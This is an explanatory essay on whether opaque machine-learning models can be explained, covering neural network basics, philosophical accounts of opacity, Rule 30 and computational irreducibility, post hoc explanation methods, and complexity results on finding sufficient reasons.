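# Can Opaque Machine-Learning Models Be Explained? Complexity, Rules and the Evidence

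## What an opaque model is and what about it is hidden

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that another program has adjusted to fit examples, and only slightly on rules that a person wrote. Such models sort medical images, score loan applications and, in the form of large language models, hold conversations and write software. An engineer can print every number in a large model and repeat every step of its arithmetic, and still be unable to explain why it labelled one scan as cancerous and the next as healthy. A system is opaque to anyone who does not know or cannot grasp how it works, so a model may be opaque to one person and not to another. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model produces its outputs, and also the name of the research field that tries to increase that understanding.

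### Weights, neurons and training

Most of the models that people call opaque are neural networks. The name is historical: Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook, trace it to a 1943 mathematical model of the brain cell and add that modern language networks no longer draw on biology. A neuron, in this sense, is a small unit of calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. One very common function leaves a positive sum alone and replaces a negative one with zero. A neuron with inputs x1 and x2 then produces

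a = max(0, w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b)

and the result, a, is its activation for that input. Neurons sit in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Weights and biases together are the model's parameters, though people often say "the weights" and mean both.

Training sets the weights. A training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and goes on to the next example. People choose the network's layout, the examples and the measure of error, but not the weights. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and only the activations differ from one input to the next.

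Language models do this kind of arithmetic on text. The model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text so far into a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, after the words "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, so a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 runs. If it draws "all" in the example, the most likely next token is "the", with a probability of 0.77.

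The first and longest stage of training has the model guess the next token in an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights after each wrong guess. Later stages train the model to follow instructions, match human preferences and solve problems with checkable answers. All of these stages work by changing weights, so an engineer cannot point to a line of code as the reason for a particular reply.

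### A network worked by hand

The textbook's chapter *Neural Networks* contains an example small enough to do on paper, which it takes from Goodfellow and colleagues (2016). Two inputs, x1 and x2, are each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). Two neurons feed one output:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

When both inputs are on, h1 is 2, h2 is 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. There are only a few cases in total.

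| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, and 0 otherwise. The phrase "exactly one" does not appear in the three formulas, so someone who has only the formulas can calculate any output but still has to notice the pattern. Knowing the rule lets them predict all four outputs without calculating and see what would change them. For example, if one input is on, switching on the other changes the output to 0.

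The description "exactly one input is on" also fits other networks. For example, the network g1 = max(0, x1 − x2), g2 = max(0, x2 − x1) and y = g1 + g2 produces the same four outputs as the textbook's network but computes them differently. In the textbook's network, h1 counts the inputs that are on, h2 becomes active only when both are on, and the weight of −2 then cancels the count. The alternative network compares the inputs, and each of its neurons is active only when one particular input is on alone. The description is therefore true of both networks but doesn't explain how either one computes its output.

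Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the output. "It counts the active inputs and cancels the count at two" is a faithful explanation of the textbook's network and a false one of the alternative, but comparing their outputs on the four inputs can't reveal this. An intervention can, by deliberately changing an activation or a weight and observing the effect on the output. Researchers call it ablation when they switch a part off. Holding h2 at zero in the textbook's network raises the output for two active inputs from 0 to 2 and leaves the other three outputs unchanged. Holding g2 at zero in the alternative network leaves the output for two active inputs at 0 but lowers the output for x2 alone from 1 to 0.

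The networks also produce different outputs outside the four cases. When each input is ½, the textbook's network produces 1 and the alternative produces 0. An explanation in terms of "on" and "off" doesn't cover half-on inputs, so anyone who relies on it needs to know the range of inputs over which it holds.

### Nine parameters and 405 billion

The textbook's network has nine parameters: six weights and three biases, two of which are zero. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion, and Jurafsky and Martin put the largest models at many trillions. Just reading out Llama's parameters at one a second would take nearly 13,000 years. The table of cases grows even faster. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, and current models accept prompts of many thousands of tokens. A reader also can't count on finding neurons with one clear job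 each, like h2. The textbook's weights were chosen for teaching, whereas training has no such aim. According to one hypothesis, called superposition, large networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap.

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, take it as an axiom that learned models "are no different than classical models, except in size". They define a model as any fixed function that, given some parameters, turns a measurement into a prediction, so Newton's law of gravity and a neural network are both models. In their view, interpretability depends mainly on a model's form. Newton's law, for example, is equally easy to understand whatever the value of the gravitational constant.

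That last point does not carry over well to networks. Changing the −2 in the textbook's example to −1 leaves the form the same, but the output is now 1 whenever at least one input is on, instead of only when exactly one is. In a neural network the form is generic, and almost everything a person would want explained is in the values. Gambhir and colleagues accept that special values, such as zero, can make a model simpler to read, but in a trained network ordinary values matter just as much, and there are billions of them.

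### Secrecy, skill and scale

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or government may keep a system secret. The person looking at it may lack the training to read code or mathematics. The third source is scale, because the calculation involves so many quantities at once that it does not fit what Burrell called "the demands of human-scale reasoning", and even experts cannot follow it.

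The distinction matters for the common proposal that developers should publish their models. Some already do. The creator of an open-weight model releases all the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run it; the creator of a closed-weight model lets people use it only through a website, an app or a programming interface. Publication ends secrecy about the model itself, but a journalist who downloads Llama still lacks the training to interpret its weights. An engineer can record every activation and ablate any neuron, but still faces 405 billion parameters without a description like "exactly one input is on" of what they compute. Companies that build closed models have always been in the engineer's position, because they hold their own weights. Gambhir and colleagues attribute the obscurity of common language models to users' lack of access, but that can be only part of the reason.

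Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, object more generally to equating seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. Access is still useful, because without the weights an outsider can only vary the inputs and watch the outputs. In the small example, this distinguishes the two networks only if the outsider tries values other than 0 and 1, and even then it does not show what h2 or g2 does. With the weights, the outsider can also intervene on the network. But even an open-weight release may keep the training data secret.

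An expert with full access to a system may understand one aspect of it and not another. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data used. For the textbook's network, these would roughly be knowing the rule "exactly one input is on", knowing what h1 and h2 each contribute to computing it, and knowing that on a certain machine, with both inputs on, h1 came out as 2 and h2 as 1.

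Creel argues, with examples from ordinary science, that a person can have any of these without the others. Astronomers on the Dark Energy Survey knew their algorithm but had misjudged how it was implemented in code. When they ran the same model through two standard cosmology packages and compared the results, they found coding errors that their field had not noticed. On telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics, so a scientist could understand both the algorithm and the code perfectly and still get corrupted data. Only a study of the particular run would uncover the cause.

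In Creel's account, deep neural networks fail mainly on functional transparency. An observer with the weights and an input image could in principle trace every neuron's response up to the final classification, but would still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. Part of the confusion is that a machine-learning system involves two algorithms. Engineers wrote the learning algorithm and understand it well, but they cannot state the learned algorithm, which the weights carry out.

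Creel also rejects the idea that a model is transparent if a person can step through the calculation for a prediction in reasonable time. One path through a system may be easy to follow while the rest is not. For example, tracing the small network on the input (0, 0) yields a string of zeros, which isn't enough to guess the rule.

### Developers, auditors and the people affected

Because large models are so hard to read directly, many methods work from outside. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Creel's main example is LIME, which queries a model on inputs similar to one case and fits a much simpler formula that imitates the model's answers to them. For a system that diagnoses illness, LIME might give "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" as the grounds for a diagnosis of flu. The system itself weighs hundreds or thousands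 of small factors and never produces such a list.

Creel still counts the list as a gain in transparency, because a doctor could not use a trace of the neurons and a short list can reveal an odd correlation. Creel calls LIME's access to the decision faithful, meaning that the listed items do affect the decision. This is a weaker standard than requiring the explanation to match the model's process, and Creel's own description of LIME counts against calling it faithful in that stricter sense. A claim that a method gives faithful explanations is hard to judge until its author says which standard applies.

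What counts as a good explanation depends on who is asking. Under Paul Humphreys' widely cited definition, a process is opaque to a particular knower at a particular time. Greif adds in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people differ in their interests as well as their knowledge, and often share no standard for which elements of a process are relevant.

Developers want to find faults and remove them. Google researchers once generated images to match what an image classifier had learned to label as dumbbells, and the pictures came out with arms attached. They suspected that the training photographs had seldom shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Creel notes that researchers usually deal with such a fault by retraining the model, perhaps with pictures of dumbbells on their own, rather than trying to find and edit the neurons responsible. A partial explanation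 can therefore be enough for a repair, although the summary of American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) warns that engineers cannot repair technology they do not understand. The developer still does not know what else the retraining has changed.

An auditor, who checks a model on behalf of a regulator, a court or a customer, has wider questions. The auditor needs to know whether the model has some property across all the cases it will meet, and whether the developer's account of it is true. An explanation of one decision settles neither question. Sometimes the auditor also has to look beyond the model. Creel discusses the scores that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again, which often rely on the number of prior arrests. Where the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same conduct, the bias enters through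 the data, and an auditor who read only the algorithm and the code would miss it.

Defendants want something narrower and more urgent, which is the reasons for one decision in terms they can check and contest. They want to know whether a recorded fact was wrong, or whether a different fact would have changed the score. A complete and faithful description of the model would be useless for this, while a short list of factors might be exactly what they need. But defendants are also the people least able to tell a true list from a merely plausible one, because they have neither the model's weights nor the skill to test it.

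These differences affect which question a person asks about a model, but not the answer. Whether h2 cancels the count in the textbook's network doesn't depend on who asks, and an intervention will show whether it does. An engineer who has the weights of a large language model has every number and operation in it, just as a reader has those of the nine-parameter network. The reader can get from the small network's arithmetic to "exactly one input is on" in a minute with a pencil. Nobody has done the equivalent for a whole large model, even though every rule in it is known.

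## Arguments over whether known rules make a system intelligible

Nobody has yet explained a whole large model, but that does not show that it is impossible. A system is complex if it has many parts or takes many steps. It is unintelligible to someone if no description they could grasp would let them understand what it does. A litre of air is complex, since it contains more molecules than anyone could list, yet a schoolchild can learn why its pressure rises with heat. Conversely, mathematicians have been unable for forty years to answer simple questions about some systems with a one-line rule.

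### Opacity and what counts as relevant

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines two kinds of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at time t if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. It is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes knowing them all impossible. As San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, an agent can learn more about a process until it stops being opaque in the weaker sense, whereas essential opacity lasts as long as the agent's capacities stay the same. San Pedro also argues that opacity comes in degrees, so people may be able to reduce it even where they can't remove it.

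Humphreys holds that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because no person or group could follow so many steps at such speed. The arithmetic of a large language model seems to qualify easily, but this depends on which elements of the process count as "relevant", and Humphreys lets that vary with the kind of process. One mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to write down. A language model is essentially opaque to all of us if every multiplication in it is relevant, but if the relevant elements are larger units, like the neuron in the textbook's network that cancels the count, a person might come to know all of them.

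Even knowing every step would not make a system intelligible. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks each molecule in a glass of water. Its output would be "a mountain of computer tape", and nobody could find turbulence or temperature in it without already having those concepts. An engineer with a full record of a model's activations faces a similar problem.

### Rule 30 and the limits of shortcuts

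Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, has given one of the best-known reasons to doubt that simple rules make a system's behaviour intelligible. He calls a process computationally irreducible if its result cannot be found much faster than by carrying out its steps. Newton's physics often provides a faster way. KMWorld's *AI's new type of knowledge* gives the example of a falling coin, where a formula gives the time the fall takes without the need to work out the coin's position at each moment.

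Wolfram's favourite example of the opposite is Rule 30, a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that a fixed rule turns into a new row, again and again. Each cell is 0 (white) or 1 (black). A new cell depends on the three cells above it:

new cell = left XOR (middle OR right)

"Middle OR right" is 1 if at least one of those two cells is 1, and XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ. The process starts from a single 1 with endless zeros on both sides.

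| Row | Cells, without the outer zeros | Centre cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 0 0 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 |

For example, the centre cell of row 2 has three 1s above it. "Middle OR right" is 1, and the left cell is also 1. These two values don't differ, so the new cell is 0.

Read downwards, the centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and then looks like a series of coin tosses. According to Wolfram Science, the website of Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science*, 500,768 of the column's first million cells are black and the sequence does not repeat within them. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered money for answers to three questions about the column: whether it ever settles into a repeating pattern, whether the two colours occur equally often in the long run, and whether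 working out the nth cell always takes at least about n steps. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website about the problem, listed all three as open in October 2026.

The third question is about irreducibility. Running the rule up to row n takes a number of cell updates proportional to n². *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* (Natal and Al-saadi, 2024) reduces the time to the order of n²/log n by combining the rule with itself in advance, so that one application jumps several rows. This uses more memory, and the saving is modest because the logarithm grows very slowly (in base 2, the logarithm of a million is about 20). Work from September 2026 leaves the question open. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) contains quick formulas for cells on a given diagonal, but someone first has to construct the formula, and the paper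 gives no minimum for the computation a centre cell requires. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) rules out a centre column that settles permanently on one colour, but longer repeating patterns remain possible. Nobody has found a large shortcut to the centre column or proved that none exists, so the standard example of irreducibility is still a conjecture.

Even if the conjecture is true, parts of the pattern can be explained, and one explanation takes only a few lines. Each row starts one place further left than the row before, so the cells above a row's fourth cell are the second, third and fourth cells of the previous row. From row 2 onwards, every row begins 1, 1, 0, so the rule makes the next row's fourth cell 1 XOR (0 OR the old fourth cell), which is the opposite of the old one. The fourth cell is therefore 0 in even rows and 1 in odd rows. Anyone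 can tell from this that row 1,000,000 begins 1, 1, 0, 0 without computing the rows before it.

The right side of the pattern is also ordered. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* proves that patterns nest inside one another there, and the diagonals parallel to the right edge all repeat with periods that are powers of 2. This order doesn't help with the centre column, which moves onto deeper diagonals as the pattern grows. According to *Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler*, the 54th diagonal from the right repeats only every 4,194,304 rows.

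Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* ties the success of machine learning to computational irreducibility. In this view, training picks out something that happens to work from the enormous variety of things computations can do, rather than building an orderly mechanism, and there may be no explanation of why it works beyond the fact that it does. Wolfram's argument makes it plausible that some of a network's behaviour is like Rule 30's centre column, but it doesn't establish how much. Rule 30 also produces orderly behaviour, which people found by looking for it.

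Irreducibility also matters less for some questions about a model than for others. Running a language model on one prompt to see its answer takes little computation, so a shortcut would save little. An auditor who wants to know whether there is any prompt that will produce a certain answer has a harder problem, because no one can run every prompt. But an irreducible system can still have properties that someone can prove for every case. For example, the claim that "every row from row 2 onwards begins 1, 1, 0" covers infinitely many rows and has a short proof.

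### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording take a different view in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019). They argue that a short program can specify a network's layout and learning procedure, but that the trained network is a mass of weights with no comparably compact description.

This is a good account of why developers understand their methods better than their models, but it is a weaker reason to stop looking for explanations of trained networks. The program is short only because it leaves out the training examples. The same procedure and examples could also produce either of two networks that work differently, like the two "exactly one input is on" networks. Someone who wants to know what will happen when a particular neuron is off needs to know which network they have.

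Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, raises the possibility that no short description of a trained network exists. Nguyen notes that large collections of molecules are also complex, so complexity alone can't explain why networks are hard to understand. Molecules have well-defined properties that chemists can work with, whereas a network's learned features often have no obvious meaning.

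Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, claims to prove that the abilities that make large language models (LLMs) valuable are exactly the ones that rules can't capture. Cheng supposes that someone could fully explain an LLM by writing human-readable rules that describe its behaviour on every input. Those rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and turning their knowledge into if-then rules. Expert systems turned out to be much weaker than LLMs, so Cheng concludes that such rules can't exist.

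The term "expert system" changes meaning partway through the argument. At first it covers any readable set of rules, and then only the sets that engineers managed to write by hand. The failure of hand-written systems is evidence of how hard it is to get rules out of experts in interviews, but not of what rules somebody might extract from a working model whose every activation they can record and change. The last step doesn't follow either, because the part of a model's behavior that rules can't capture need not contain all the value. For example, a rule that correctly described how a model adds two numbers would describe something useful.

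Cheng also argues that some knowledge can't be captured by if-then rules, however many someone writes, because it involves variables that continuously depend on each other. The example is Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese parable who cuts up oxen with perfect skill. The best angle of his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade already is, which depends on the force of the last cut. Cheng may be right about if-then rules, but the planets also pull on one another continuously, and Newton's law describes that pull in one line. Cheng also describes a language model as billions of parameters influencing one another all at once. This fits poorly with how a trained model runs, because the weights are fixed and the calculation goes through the layers in order.

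Cheng's remaining claim is about completeness, and Cheng also supports it with a theorem that any explanation much simpler than the model must fail on some inputs. Cheng accepts that local and approximate explanations are useful for science and safety. This removes much of the conflict with interpretability research, little of which depends on describing every response to every input.

Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, argues that it is a mistake to ask for the rules behind a model's use of words, because human language has no such rules. The paper draws on W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit goes by. The word could mean the rabbit, its ears or the animal in a certain position, and pointing won't settle which. The paper also draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning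 from use in shared activities, which he called language games, and not from a rule that fixes every application in advance. Demichelis compares the linguist to an image classifier that learned to apply "wolf" to snow because the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow.

The wolf example shows that a partial answer can be useful. Researchers can test whether the snow affects the label by greying it out, or by pasting a wolf onto grass, and seeing what the classifier does. They don't need a theory of what "wolf" means to do this. The test won't give an exact definition of the classifier's "wolf" category, and Demichelis is probably right that none is available, but it does answer a causal question, and a developer who knows the answer can find better pictures.

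### Levels of description

In *Vision* (1982), David Marr, who studied vision in brains and machines, used a cash register to explain how one system can have several correct descriptions. The top level, which he called computational, describes what the machine does and why. It adds, and addition is the right operation because shoppers expect to pay nothing if they buy nothing, and to pay the same total whatever order their goods are rung up in. The next level describes the method, including how the machine represents numbers. It might use decimal digits, start from the right and carry. The lowest level describes the physical mechanism, such as toothed wheels or electronic circuits.

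A shopper who knows that a mechanical cash register adds can predict the total and spot a mistake without knowing how its wheels work, but a repairer needs to understand the wheels. Neither description makes the other unnecessary, and a complete list of wheel positions would not explain why the machine adds instead of multiplying.

Carlos Zednik has applied Marr's three levels of analysis to machine learning. The top level covers what a system does and why, the middle level covers how it does it, and the bottom level covers where in the machinery it happens. Different people need answers at different levels. Someone refused a loan mostly wants to know why, while a developer who has to repair the model wants to know how and where. Fleisher (2022) notes in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that both Zednik and Creel use Marr's levels to divide up the opacity that remains even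 for experts.

The cash register is an easier case than a trained network because its designers chose addition, then a method, then the wheels. Nobody chose the trained network's method, and Nguyen objects that researchers often can't tell whether to attribute a behaviour to single neurons, interactions between layers, the training data or some mixture. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reply in effect that there need not be one right place to look. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating any of these as the only real level. Sparse autoencoders (networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a few active features from a very large set) produce coarser or finer features depending on their settings. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing a network by how well it supports causal understanding,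 prediction and intervention, and they don't see this variation as a failure to find the true parts.

That standard is sensible, but it doesn't make all divisions equally good. Researchers can choose their level, but they still need experiments to determine whether their claims at that level are correct.

### Idealisation or rationalisation

A higher-level description leaves things out. Demichelis recalls a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which an empire's mapmakers draw a map as large as the empire, and later generations find it useless. An explanation of a model also has to contain less than the model does, but what remains may be false.

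This worry applies most strongly to post hoc explanations such as LIME's simple formulas. Fleisher quotes Boris Babic and colleagues, who call the result "ersatz understanding" because people believe they understand the model better but don't. Cynthia Rudin shares this suspicion and would rather have developers use models simple enough to read. Fleisher calls this worry the rationalisation objection. Its three premises are that the explanation computes a different function from the model, that it doesn't always match the model's outputs, and that an explanation with both faults probably gives no significant understanding.

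Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because many of the best models in science have both faults. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas to its amount. It treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up almost no space and don't attract each other, though no such molecules exist. Biologists use a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually to explain why vampire bats share food. These falsehoods, called idealisations, make a model simple enough to use, mark some factors as making no difference, or set real influences aside so that one pattern stands out. Fleisher argues that LIME's formulas can do all three.

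The "exactly one input is on" network supports this reply but also shows its limits. The straight-line formula that best fits the network's four cases, when all count equally, gives both inputs a weight of zero and always outputs ½. This is a poor explanation, since switching either input always changes the network's output. LIME avoids the problem by giving more importance to cases close to the one being explained. Near the case with both inputs off, such a formula correctly shows that switching on either input raises the output, but it also wrongly implies that switching on both does. So a formula like this can be a useful idealisation for small changes but false for larger ones, and its user has to know which changes it covers.

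Physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, but a user of LIME gets a new formula for each decision and may not know where it stops being accurate. Fleisher says that LIME's formulas should be judged by the same standards as other scientific models, such as accuracy and predictive power, and admits that many current uses may not meet them. LIME and SHAP, another popular method, often rank different features as most important to the same decision. Fleisher's argument therefore shows that post hoc explanations can give understanding, but each one has to be tested to see whether it does.

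### Trust without understanding

Some philosophers think that explanation is the wrong thing to demand. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that people can be justified in believing the results of an opaque simulation if the process that produces them is reliable. Evidence of reliability includes checks of the code, comparisons of the results with the world, tests of whether the results hold up when assumptions change, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgement. Maya Krishnan makes a related argument about machine learning in *Against Interpretability* (2020). Krishnan argues that the concept of interpretability is unclear and that people mostly want it for other purposes, such as catching errors or discrimination, which they can often pursue directly.

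A recent proof in mathematics is an extreme example. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof passed several independent checks, so mathematicians have excellent grounds for believing the theorem. But Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Brumfiel (2026) asks in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution* whether anyone will ever understand the proof.

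A proof checker works well because mathematicians can state exactly what counts as success. Nobody can do that for most uses of a language model, so evidence of reliability has to come from tests on samples. Nguyen writes that in AI such testing "substitutes" for understanding, and also describes how it goes wrong. Test questions may have been in the training data. Image classifiers recognise cows much better on grass than on a beach, so a high score on ordinary photographs is weak evidence of performance on unusual ones. Developers have no general method for identifying in advance which new inputs are too different from the training data for the scores to apply. A record of reliability is evidence about conditions like those in the record, and people often need some idea of how the model works to judge whether new conditions are similar.

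Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds that opacity can make even a reliable system hard to improve after one of its rare failures. Investigators of an aeroplane crash work backwards from the wreckage and the flight recorder to the cause, and the industry learns from it. If a language model contributes to a disaster, investigators may establish what its output was but not which internal states led to it.

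The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Schliesser's essay, observed that relying on human experts is opaque in much the same way. People do trust doctors without following their reasoning. Another commenter replied that trust in experts rests on training, peer review and long familiarity with human beings, and that users of language models often skip all of this. The comparison seems to show the difference between the two cases fairly well. Reliability can justify trust in an opaque source, but somebody has to collect the evidence for it, and the evidence for experts includes their ability to answer questions about their reasons.

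### What an explanation should let its holder do

On Fleisher's account, a person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation that contains information about causes and can use that information. We can therefore test an explanation by asking what it enables someone to predict, change or justify, without first deciding whether the whole system is intelligible. For example, if a bank's model refuses a loan and the explanation is that the applicant's income was too low, we can ask what someone can do with that information.

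An explanation that is good for prediction lets someone predict how the model will treat other applicants before running it on them. The explanation should state which cases it covers, such as applicants with similar debts, and its predictions should be more accurate than an obvious guess like "the model refuses most people". Accurate predictions don't show that the explanation is faithful to the model's process.

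An explanation meets a more demanding standard if it lets people change the system's decisions. Raising only the stated income should turn the refusal into an approval at about the level the explanation implies, and changing a factor it treats as irrelevant should not affect the decision. An applicant can use that knowledge to apply again with a better chance. A developer who wants to change the model needs to know more, because knowing that income matters doesn't show which weights to adjust or what else adjusting them would change.

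Experiments on a model cannot justify its decisions on their own. Fleisher points out that a bank owes a loan applicant the true reason for its decision, so if the decision depended on the applicant's postcode, an explanation based on income fails, however sensible it sounds. Interventions on the model can expose such a false explanation. But even if income did drive the decision, the bank must still show that refusing a loan at that income is fair, which requires arguments about lending rather than about the network.

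## Mathematical results on how hard explanations are to find

A sufficient reason is a strict kind of explanation: a set of input values that fixes a model's output whatever values the other inputs take. For example, an applicant's low income is a sufficient reason for a bank's refusal if the model refuses everyone with that income. Because the definition is exact, computer scientists can prove theorems about how much computation it takes to find a sufficient reason.

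### A sufficient reason worked by hand

Suppose a loan model has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes

f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3)

The model approves a loan (output 1) if the applicant has a steady job (x1) and either savings (x2) or a guarantor (x3). For an applicant with a job and savings but no guarantor, the input is (1, 1, 0), and the model approves the loan. To find out which of these facts were enough for approval, we hold some fixed and check whether changing the others can alter the output.

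| Values held fixed | Can the other inputs change the output? |
|---|---|
| none | Yes: (0, 0, 0) gives 0 |
| x1 = 1 | Yes: (1, 0, 0) gives 0 |
| x2 = 1 | Yes: (0, 1, 0) gives 0 |
| x3 = 0 | Yes: (0, 0, 0) gives 0 |
| x1 = 1, x3 = 0 | Yes: (1, 0, 0) gives 0 |
| x2 = 1, x3 = 0 | Yes: (0, 1, 0) gives 0 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | No: (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) both give 1 |

The smallest sufficient reason is {x1, x2}. The job and the savings settled the matter, and the missing guarantor made no difference.

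A quicker method starts with all the facts and drops them one at a time, as long as the remaining facts still guarantee the same output. This gives a reason with no unnecessary facts, but not always the smallest one. For example, an applicant with no steady job, no savings and no guarantor is refused. Dropping "no steady job" first leaves "no savings and no guarantor", although "no steady job" alone is enough for a refusal.

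An exhaustive search for an explanation soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. Each input can be fixed, free with the value 0, or free with the value 1, so a full search of n inputs takes 3ⁿ checks. That is 27 checks for three inputs and about 3.5 billion for 20. A computer doing a billion checks a second would finish the search in a few seconds for 20 inputs, but would need about 23 million years for 50.

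### P, NP and the levels above

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, n. A problem is in the class P if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Doubling n multiplies n³ by eight, while an exponential time such as 2ⁿ doubles each time n increases by one.

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of the variables makes a given logical formula true. Such a setting may be hard to find but is easy to check. SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as SAT. In the class coNP, the "no" answers have short proofs.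 Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for an NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe that none exists, which would mean that P and NP differ. The hardness results below depend on that assumption or on similar ones.

Finding a small sufficient reason seems harder than the problems in NP. Someone who claims that a network has one with at most k inputs can name the set, but a checker must still confirm that every way of filling in the other inputs gives the same output. Problems with this pattern, "there is a choice such that for every case…", form the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Higher levels add more alternations of "there is" and "for every". Another class, #P, covers problems of counting solutions.

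### Which models make which questions easy

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses these classes to test the common belief that some types of model are easier to interpret than others. It compares three types, all with inputs and outputs of 0 or 1. A free binary decision diagram is a flowchart of questions about the inputs, in which each input comes up at most once along any route. Decision trees are a special case. A perceptron adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. A multilayer network has layers of neurons like those in the textbook's network.

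| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs flip the output? | in P | in P | NP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | in P | in P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | NP-complete | in P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the free inputs give 1? | in P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

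The loan model can be written as a perceptron that approves if 2·x1 + x2 + x3 is at least 3, and it shows why sufficient reasons are easy to find for perceptrons. For the applicant (1, 1, 0), we rank the inputs by how far their current values push towards approval. The job contributes 2, the savings 1, and the missing guarantor −1. We then fix inputs from the top of the list and assume the worst about the rest. The job alone guarantees a total of only 2, but the job and savings together guarantee 3, which is enough for approval. Sorting can replace the search because what each input adds to the total never depends on the others.

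In a multilayer network, the effect of one input can depend on the others, because neurons can act as logic gates. For inputs of 0 and 1, the textbook's h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) is an AND gate and max(0, 1 − x) is a NOT gate, so we can turn any logical formula into a network in polynomial time. If we also had a fast way to check sufficient reasons in networks, we could solve SAT, the problem of deciding whether some input makes a formula true. We could build the formula's network and run it with every input set to 0. If the output was 1, the formula can be true. If the output was 0, we could check whether the empty set is a sufficient reason for it, meaning that the output is 0 for every input. The formula can be true only if that check fails. Because SAT is NP-complete, a fast check for networks would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

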